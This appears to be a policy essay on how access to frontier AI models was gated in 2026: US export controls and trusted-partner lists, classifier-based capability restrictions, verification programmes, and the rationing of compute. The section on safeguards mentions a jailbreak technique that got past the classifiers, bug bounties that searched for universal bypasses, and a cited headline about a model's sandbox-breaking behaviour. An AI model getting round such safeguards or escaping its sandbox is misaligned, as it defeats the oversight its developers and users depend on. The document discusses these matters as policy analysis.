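Export controls usually stop companies from selling things such as advanced chips to certain foreign buyers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department also controls software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. Because a foreigner can learn this information without anyone sending it abroad, the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as a foreign person, but a Canadian with permanent US residency does not.

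Commerce normally introduces controls through published rules, but it can also privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence, by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter was known to cover every foreign national in the world.

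Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, a risk Lutnick called unacceptable, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this worry some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the second provision against people from every country, including allies.

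It is also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. The law fits the model's weights well, because a copy of them is plainly technology that someone can hand over. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that some of those staff might be needed to fix the flaw.

Rozenshtein also considers whether the model's answers could be the export, since instructions for a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any type of answer. Answers the model has not yet given provide at most potential access to technology, and Commerce has said that potential access is not a release.

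The broadest theory is that using a model is an export, even if the user receives only ordinary replies. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to do this itself.

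Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, but giving the compiled version to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. On this reading, the government's legal case was weak for ordinary customers and much stronger for staff who could access the weights.

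Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so no court had to settle the question quickly. Four members of the House, two from each party, had also written to Lutnick, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked him to answer by 26 June whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access.

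The order created work for businesses that had never thought of themselves as exporters. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that might send requests to the two models, including coding software that automatically switched to the newest version. A company whose sales software passed a foreign employee's question to a controlled model might be making a deemed export without knowing it.

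### The approved customers for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 series in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that, at the government's request, the company would begin with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. O'Brien put the number of partners at about 20 and noted that OpenAI had not publicly named any of them.

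Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview, according to *The Federal Gate* (Park, 2026). That is closer to asking officials' permission than to sharing names with them. Meanwhile CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions (Quartz, 2026). Partners were therefore using the models while officials were still testing them, although the executive order envisages the government getting access before partners do.

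Officials were interested in what Sol, the largest model, could do in coding, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said that Sol had not crossed the most serious cyber threshold in its safety policy, but acknowledged that tests could not capture every way people might use the model. The restriction also covered Terra, which OpenAI described as a model for everyday work that performed about as well as the public GPT-5.5, and Luna, its cheapest model. Small businesses that wanted to use Luna for routine tasks such as sorting invoices therefore had to wait too.

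OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners in other countries. The company accepted the restriction as the best route to a wider release, which followed in July. Its agreement is weak evidence that the process was voluntary, because it had just seen what happened to its main competitor. Altman's public objection was narrower. In a post quoted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), he called extensive safety testing reasonable but disliked "the government picking the customers".

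### How Anthropic's models came back

Also on 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter exempting certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A source cited by Fatimah said that more than 100 American companies and institutions, including many of the largest, would get access. The administration did not explain how it had vetted them. The table shows which customers could use each company's new models as the month went on.

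| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | Selected Glasswing partners | Not yet announced |
| 12 June, evening | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet announced |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US organisations | About 20 approved partners |
| 1 July | Anyone | Approved US organisations, with talks about others | About 20 approved partners |

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again before Fable 5, which Anthropic had designed for the public. This makes sense if officials trusted the approved organisations more than they trusted Fable's safeguards. The order had originally been based on nationality, but the second letter also covered the partners' foreign employees, so access now depended on a person's employer. A French engineer at an approved American electricity company could use Mythos 5, while an American at a company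 that was not on the list could not.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary coding.

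Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The customers who had lost access had no part in the negotiations. A company in Anthropic's position has good reason to consult officials before its next launch, even if no law requires it, because officials have shown they can take a product off sale within hours.

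One argument for letting a government act this quickly is that if a jailbreak had really turned a public model into a powerful hacking tool, attackers could have used it for weeks while officials drafted a rule. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The June order met none of those conditions. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication in the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Neither fact proves that officials meant to punish the company, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test.

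### Gold Eagle and an unexplained list

In mid-July the White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle to find and fix software flaws with private companies. It sounds like the clearinghouse for sharing vulnerabilities that the June executive order called for, but a person familiar with the programme told CNBC that it would also give the White House approval over which companies could use new AI models (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a reprint of CNBC's report). One source said that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases like Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

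A White House official denied this, saying that the government does not approve releases by private companies, that all testing is voluntary, and that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases. The denial deserves some weight because CNBC's sources were anonymous. But both accounts could be accurate, because in June OpenAI formally made its own decision and still limited its launch at the government's request. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argues that if companies cannot release their best models until officials accept the partner list, the government controls distribution in practice, without a law or a regulator.

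Sacks, a member of Trump's circle, attacked the trend. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, arguing that other countries would not follow America's rules if it slowed itself down. A month earlier he had defended the order against Fable 5. The two positions are consistent if one treats the June order as an emergency measure and his objection as only to making approval routine.

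Sacks's argument is stronger for ordinary work than for hacking. A foreign business that can't buy GPT-5.6 for drafting contracts can use Kimi K3 instead, and an American company loses the sale. But Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws, so restricting the strongest hacking tools could still give defenders time. When a partner list covers a whole general-purpose model, American companies also lose the ordinary business.

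By August the government had finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would limit which employees could access a model during the review, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. It was still unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner after the government's 30-day review, or whether a foreign government could.

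By September, companies were competing to get onto the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America. If a bank gets a better model a few weeks before other banks do, it can use the model to improve its software, write analysis and win clients, as well as to repair its security. The choice of partners therefore has commercial consequences even if officials think only about defence.

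Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had complained in June that political appointees were deciding "company by company" with no law, process or oversight. People had made a similar complaint about Anthropic when it chose the Glasswing partners. A government has a better claim than a company to make such choices, since voters can remove it and courts can review its decisions. But Anthropic published the names of its launch partners and said broadly how it chose later ones, while the administration explained neither its list nor its methods. A court can do little for an excluded company if the company doesn't know what criteria the government used.

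No public evidence shows that officials used the list to reward friends or punish critics. The same arrangement would be more worrying with a superhuman advisor, because those seeking access might include newspapers investigating the administration, states suing it, and law firms representing its opponents. Officials could delay their access by approving other customers first, without openly refusing anyone.

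### Allies lose their place in the queue

The June order applied to friendly countries as much as to China. The EU's cybersecurity agency and foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for access when Lutnick lifted the controls. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian that month. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, they did not discuss the order, and the meeting settled little.

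Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He writes that it may have reflected a real security concern, or an excessive response to one. Americans lost access to the models too, which fits that view. But the motive makes little practical difference to a European hospital or ministry that depends on an American model and now knows that a decision in Washington can remove it overnight.

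Britain was better placed than most allies because its AI Security Institute could test models before release, as it had with Fable 5. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The British institute did not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add others, including foreign partners, as quickly as possible.

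On 24 September it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it the next day. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave as a reason that "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

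The security reason has some merit, since a head start gives the government time to repair its own networks. But British banks and hospitals run much of the same software, so the delay leaves them exposed for longer. The delay may also reduce what the public learns. Britain's institute has published detailed comparisons of American models' hacking abilities, while CAISI may now be publishing less. If British testers get a model only after its launch, customers may have to decide whether to use it without an independent public assessment.

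Allies have mostly responded by trying to depend less on American companies. Around the time of the June order, the European Commission announced a package to support European AI tools and their computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI doubts that such projects can bring full independence, and the British model is too early in its design to help anyone who loses access this year.

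Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American order. The powers let regulators inspect a model, but they don't oblige a company to sell it to a European water utility or give a European ministry early use. RUSI adds that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access voluntarily because it also regulates them.

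Open-weight models offer other countries a quicker way to avoid depending on American models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries in this direction. Washington cannot switch off a copy that another government runs on its own computers. The open model is weaker, which may be acceptable for translating documents but a disadvantage when negotiating with a country whose officials have the best model.

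### Published criteria and outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposed two changes to the executive order. One concerns which models the government treats as dangerous, and the other which organisations may use them early.

Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the classified threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in research centres that the government funds but outside organisations run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for federal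 use. Liu concedes that this would take extra time and money but thinks this manageable, because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and qualified staff.

These centres would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but less so of the NSA, which is part of the department that would choose them. They could tell officials that a test was badly designed or that a rival's model had the same abilities, which would have been useful in June. They would be in a weaker position to object if officials applied the threshold harshly to a company the Pentagon disliked.

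Liu wants the standards agency NIST to consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, then publish criteria that select organisations by the work they do. A company that runs a regional power grid, for instance, could check whether it qualified and cite the criteria if officials turned it down. Published criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot. They would not shorten the queue alone, so officials would still have to say which functions come first. If officials used criteria written for cybersecurity to allocate access to a superhuman advisor, courts, opposition parties and tenants' associations would all come behind electricity companies.

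When Liu wrote, trusted-partner status still had no established criteria. In November Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, and took applications for Mythos 5.2. It is unclear whether officials were still approving the names on a partner list in November and December. They may have had less need for such a list by then if, as VandeHei reported, the administration was pulling back whole models.

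## Restricting capabilities instead of users

Domain gating gives everyone access to a model but holds back certain abilities, whereas a list of approved customers gives some organisations the whole model and everyone else none of it. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2 and get its full help with a spreadsheet or a contract, but a request to attack a computer network triggers its safeguards, whoever makes it.

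A list of approved users shuts out harmless organisations that nobody thought to include, and it offers little protection against an approved user who turns out to be dishonest. Restricting capabilities instead hinders harmless people whose work resembles something dangerous, and it misses dangerous requests that look ordinary. But nobody has to apply for access, so millions of people can use the model on the day of its release.

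### One model in two versions

Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable has extra classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development among the subjects these classifiers look for. The restriction on AI development covers work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train very large models. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to build a rival with Claude, but if the terms were the only barrier, the companies most willing to ignore them would gain the most. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but the restriction also protects its own lead, whatever the motive.

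The effect of an interruption depends on how someone uses the model. In Anthropic's apps, an older Opus model answers the blocked request and the user sees a notice, so the answer may be slightly worse. Software that uses the API gets an error unless its developer has arranged for another model to take over, so a program running overnight may stop. In a test of how well models operate a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task that the safeguards interrupted, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

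The boundary is easiest to see in cybersecurity. After Fable 5 returned to sale, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should block. They should always block ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, which help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block mock attacks and exploit writing, which security professionals do every day, until Anthropic can better limit such help to people it trusts. They should allow debugging, installing patches and investigating a break-in. Some work falls between these groups and mostly helps defenders, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but Anthropic still blocks a large share of it as a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also annoys more innocent users.

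Anthropic also treats some flaws as more dangerous than others. It lets Fable help find flaws that many public models could find, but not those that only the strongest model could. This boundary shifts as rival models improve.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to separate from useful ones in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many it considered harmless. The company chose a broad block because a more precise one would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

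### How to gate a subject

Checking every request with a powerful classifier would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic checks them in two stages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a simple detector, called a probe, that monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags those that seem to concern hacking. A separate language model then examines only the flagged conversations and decides whether to block them, taking the probe's result into account.

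OpenAI uses a similar system for GPT-5.6. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a fast classifier scans every conversation. In the two larger models, a second classifier can pause an answer while a reasoning model checks it. Suspicious behaviour can also trigger a review of the user's other conversations and, in some cases, a ban. Even Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, has safeguards, so developers of high-volume services may now face refusals and delays in legitimate work such as interpreting chemistry results.

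Classifiers leave the model's knowledge intact. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. Before training, a smaller program picks out documents on subjects such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and the developer discards them. Filtering is attractive for open-weight models because users can cheaply undo safety training, as researchers did with Llama 2-Chat. With a filtered model, users would have to teach it the missing knowledge.

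Filtering training data removes facts more reliably than it removes skill. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models by reasoning about the biology, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this. Their training data presumably included plenty of ordinary biology, and filtering all of it out would leave a model of little use to a doctor. Filtering also affects all users equally. To give a vetted vaccine researcher the missing knowledge, the developer would have to train the model further or build a second one.

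Another family of methods tries to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. During training, documents on the chosen subject change only one designated part of the network, while other documents change the rest. The developer then deletes that part from the public version and keeps it in the version for vetted users. One training run would produce a pair like Fable and Mythos, except that the public version would lack the knowledge. But subjects overlap, so some virology will end up in the rest of the network because ordinary medicine depends on it, and deleting the designated part may damage harmless abilities.

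These methods would help most against theft. Anthropic acknowledges in its June system card that a determined attempt by a highly capable state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Classifiers that run on Anthropic's computers would not protect a stolen copy. If a developer had removed the biological knowledge from the public version, a thief who took that version would get much less, but one who took the version for vetted users would still get everything.

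### What the gates stop and what they cost

Anthropic's own tests suggest that the classifiers prevent most harmful help. The June launch announcement reported that they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's hacking tests, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used publicly known tricks. A bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around the classifiers, although British government testers made some progress towards one. For Fable 5.1, the classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test set. But Anthropic chose the examples using its own definition of harm, so the result provides little evidence about kinds of harm the company did not think of.

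The restrictions withhold substantial capability. In a test that asked models to build attacks from already fixed flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on such work because Opus 4.8 usually takes over.

Anthropic has reduced the burden on ordinary users in steps.

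| 2026 | What became easier | What the public version still restricted |
|---|---|---|
| August, Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model | Virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interruptions per coding session | Mock attacks, writing exploits, and searching compiled programs for flaws |
| November, Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests | Advanced cybersecurity and biology work, which needs Mythos |

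The November figure comes from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), which adds that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as strong as the old ones. These percentages compare one version with another, so they don't show how many harmless requests the classifiers still block. They also reflect more than accuracy, because part of September's improvement came from Anthropic changing its policy to let everyone search source code for flaws.

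Errors are hard to avoid because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a developer receives 1 billion requests, of which 10,000 (1 in 100,000) are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests stops 9,900 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless requests, it interrupts about 5 million of them, or about 505 for each malicious request it stops.

Cutting the false-flag rate by 85%, the size of Anthropic's August improvement in biology, would still leave about 750,000 harmless requests flagged, or 76 for each harmful one. To flag equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless request in 100,000. Even without that improvement, a two-stage system would get closer. If the second check cleared 98% of the harmless requests flagged by the first and kept 98% of the harmful ones, about 100,000 harmless and 9,700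 harmful requests would remain, roughly ten to one. The second check, which takes more compute, would read only one request in 200. The gain would be smaller in practice because the two checks would tend to make the same mistakes.

A reported catch rate can also apply to only some attacks. Before Fable 5 returned to sale, Anthropic added a classifier with a reported catch rate of over 99%, but that rate covers only the technique that Amazon had found.

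The 5 million wrong flags would also be spread unevenly. Most people would never see one, while a toxicologist might see several an hour. If the developer reviews accounts that trigger many flags, it will repeatedly review toxicologists. With a fallback, the toxicologist still gets an answer from an older model and loses only what the best model would have added.

That difference is small on broad tests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap was larger on a coding benchmark in September, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. These averages understate the effect on specialists, because the safeguards interrupt their main work.

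Biologists lost the most from these restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes research that used Mythos and Opus models while Anthropic was blocking life science research tasks in its most capable public model. Anthropic had earlier said that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own experts' drug design work about tenfold. For some months, then, biologists at Anthropic had a far better model for their research than biologists at universities did.

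### Lifting the gate for defenders and biologists

A classifier can assess a request but not the circumstances behind it. Anthropic, explaining its cyber classifiers, writes that professional hacking differs from the criminal kind in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Someone testing a bank's defences with the bank's permission may type the same request as a criminal. Better classifiers can't fully solve this, so developers reintroduce identity vetting for particular subjects.

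Before Fable, Anthropic's plan for an earlier set of safeguards exempted some users from its classifiers' restrictions on answers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now describes three levels of access for security work, which apply to the Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
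| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without industry credentials has to show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic publishes these criteria, whereas the White House had not published any for its trusted partners. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The US government also helps review every application for Specialized Access, including any from a foreign electricity company.

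Biologists have a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. It relaxes the biology safeguards on Mythos and leaves the others in place, so a virologist gets help with viruses but not with hacking. This is more precise than approving customers for a whole model, and it makes vetting easier because reviewers need to judge only whether someone is a genuine virologist.

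Developers can also share the results of a restricted capability without giving users direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. Anthropic is therefore working with security companies to run Mythos in the background of their products. A customer might receive suggested patches but be unable to ask the model for an exploit.

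Vetting still leaves the AI company with considerable power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that security firms, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. An excluded firm may lose customers to a rival that Anthropic or OpenAI approved. But it can still use a public model for much of its work, which it could not do if the whole model required approval.

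### Can a developer gate good advice?

Cyberattacks involve fairly recognisable products, such as working exploits, and Anthropic was able to list several pages of examples to block. Its lists leave out related subjects, such as fraud that involves no malicious software, so the boundary is rough even here. Biology has its own vocabulary, which helps a classifier but also leads it to flag many students.

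Strategic planning, persuasion and policy advice have no typical product or vocabulary. A charity encouraging nervous parents to vaccinate their children and a propagandist trying to frighten them might both ask how to write for parents who distrust doctors. A finance minister might ask for help getting a budget through parliament without saying whether the aim is to pass a sensible reform or to weaken the auditors.

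Gating these subjects by topic would also affect far more ordinary requests. Suppose a tenth of the billion requests in the earlier example ask for help with a plan, an argument or a decision. A gate as broad as Fable 5's first biology gate would send 100 million requests to a weaker model, 20 times as many as the filter wrongly flagged. Most would come from people doing ordinary things such as writing a business plan or deciding whether to change jobs.

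Developers do restrict the clearest abuses. Anthropic bans election interference at every level of its cyber programme, and a network of thousands of fake accounts is about as easy to recognise as ransomware. But it is hard to measure how dangerous a model's persuasion is. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign by itself, and the model scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher level of concern about manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy for strong models and the targets were simulated people. The company can measure exploits by checking whether they work, which makes a restriction on cyber capabilities much easier to set and test.

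Advice may also give its user power even if no single answer is harmful. A government with a superhuman advisor could use it for thousands of reasonable tasks, such as drafting bills, preparing for negotiations and choosing when to call an election. An honest reviewer might approve every answer, and the government could still gain a large advantage over an opposition that lacked the advisor. Blocking particular answers would not give the opposition comparable help.

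Sharing only results also doesn't transfer well to advice. A security product can return a patch because its maker knows in advance what customers need. But people often work out what they need from an advisor by talking to it, so an advisor that doesn't accept follow-up questions isn't very useful.

A developer that considered superhuman strategic advice too dangerous for the public would probably have to withhold the whole model or weaken all of its capabilities. Its own staff, and perhaps some officials, would still have the full version.

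### Most of the model for most people

The case for restricting capabilities is that most people still get most of a model's value. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions that involved no switch to a weaker model. In the blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi answered complaints about the safeguards by pointing out that the public was never going to get Mythos, so the realistic alternative to getting answers from Opus, the weaker model, 5% of the time was getting them from Opus every time.

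That argument is strong if the developer would really have withheld the ungated model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. It is weaker if the developer uses gates to keep competitors behind, because the public then loses help it could safely have had.

The difficulty of restricting advice also benefits the public. A developer that releases a strong general model with hacking and virology restricted will find it hard to withhold the model's good advice on contracts, budgets and negotiations. A tenants' association would get that advice on the same day as its landlord, if both could afford to use the model as much as they needed. Under an approved-customer list, the landlord might get it months before the tenants.

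Restricting capabilities instead of users helps only once the developer releases the model. While Anthropic worked on Fable 5's safeguards between April and June 2026, people who wanted better advice about a lease or a pension had to wait too, even though they would probably never have asked about the subjects the safeguards cover.

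## Dividing scarce computing power among users

Once a model is on sale, permission to use it is little help to someone who cannot get the computing power to run it. Every answer uses chips that could serve someone else, and in 2026 the AI companies had too few chips to give customers everything they wanted. The most capable models make the shortage worse because they use more computing power on each question.

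### Why better answers cost more

The cost of an answer is the number of copies of the model that work on it, multiplied by the number of tokens each copy processes and the price of a token. A reply of 1,000 tokens from Fable 5.2 costs about 4 cents. Reasoning models write a long draft of their thinking before they reply, and the user pays for both. An agent that works for hours also has to keep its earlier steps in its context, which slows the chips down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could together produce 20 billion tokens a second when requests are fairly short, but only 500 million when each request includes 128,000 tokens of earlier material.

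Users can also run many copies of a model at once, either on separate parts of a job or on the same question, keeping the best answer. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, compares a 36-hour research run inside a frontier laboratory with what a customer could do in the same time. The laboratory's run uses 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,250 at list prices. A subscriber who uses a $200-a-month plan to its limit gets about 3 million.

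The benefit of extra computing power depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
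| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (difficult medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Someone with a medical question like those in HealthBench would therefore lose little by having a small allowance, while a mathematician would lose a lot. Results varied widely between models, however, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, which nobody can do when the answer is unknown. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that help and 8.3 without it.

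The newer models made better use of the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at lower token counts than most of their successors. If that pattern holds, computing power will become more valuable as models improve, and having plenty of it will be a bigger advantage.

Some of the computing power that agents use is wasted, though. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents which used more tokens did not reliably succeed more often, and that some of the high-token failures came from agents repeatedly opening and editing the same files. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that were assigned to train other models. On a school mathematics test, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks,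 extra tokens helped the agent refine its original strategy but not find a better one.

Choosing a cheaper model can save a lot of money with little loss in quality. On the AI research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, at an average cost of $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50.

### How much each person would get

Suppose a developer has 1 million chips for running its best model, and each chip produces 100 tokens a second, a speed chosen only for illustration. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the chips can run 2 million copies. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If the developer shared the chips equally among that many people, each would get about 17 minutes of one copy a week, or about 50,000 tokens, which would cost $2 at Fable 5.2's price for output.

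One person's weekly share of about 50,000 tokens would cover about three medical questions at HealthBench's usual budget. A single mathematics problem at the larger FrontierMath budget could use the weekly shares of up to 200 people. A customer who ran 1,000 copies of a model for a day on one question would use 4.3 billion tokens, equal to the weekly shares of about 86,000 people, at a price of about $173,000.

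Epoch AI's estimates of real speeds for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, can replace the illustrative speed. Dividing these estimates by the number of chips gives between 150 and 5,900 tokens per second per chip.

| Tokens per second from each chip | One person's weekly share of one copy | People whose weekly shares equal 1,000 copies for a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (illustrative) | 17 minutes | 86,000 |
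| 150 (long requests) | 25 minutes | 57,000 |
| 5,900 (short requests) | 16.5 hours | 1,450 |

The last row is too optimistic for a superhuman advisor, which would probably read long documents and work for hours. Epoch AI also guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, so the best American models would produce fewer tokens on the same chips. The assumed number of chips is about right for a leading company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips, but the company needed some of that for research and training.

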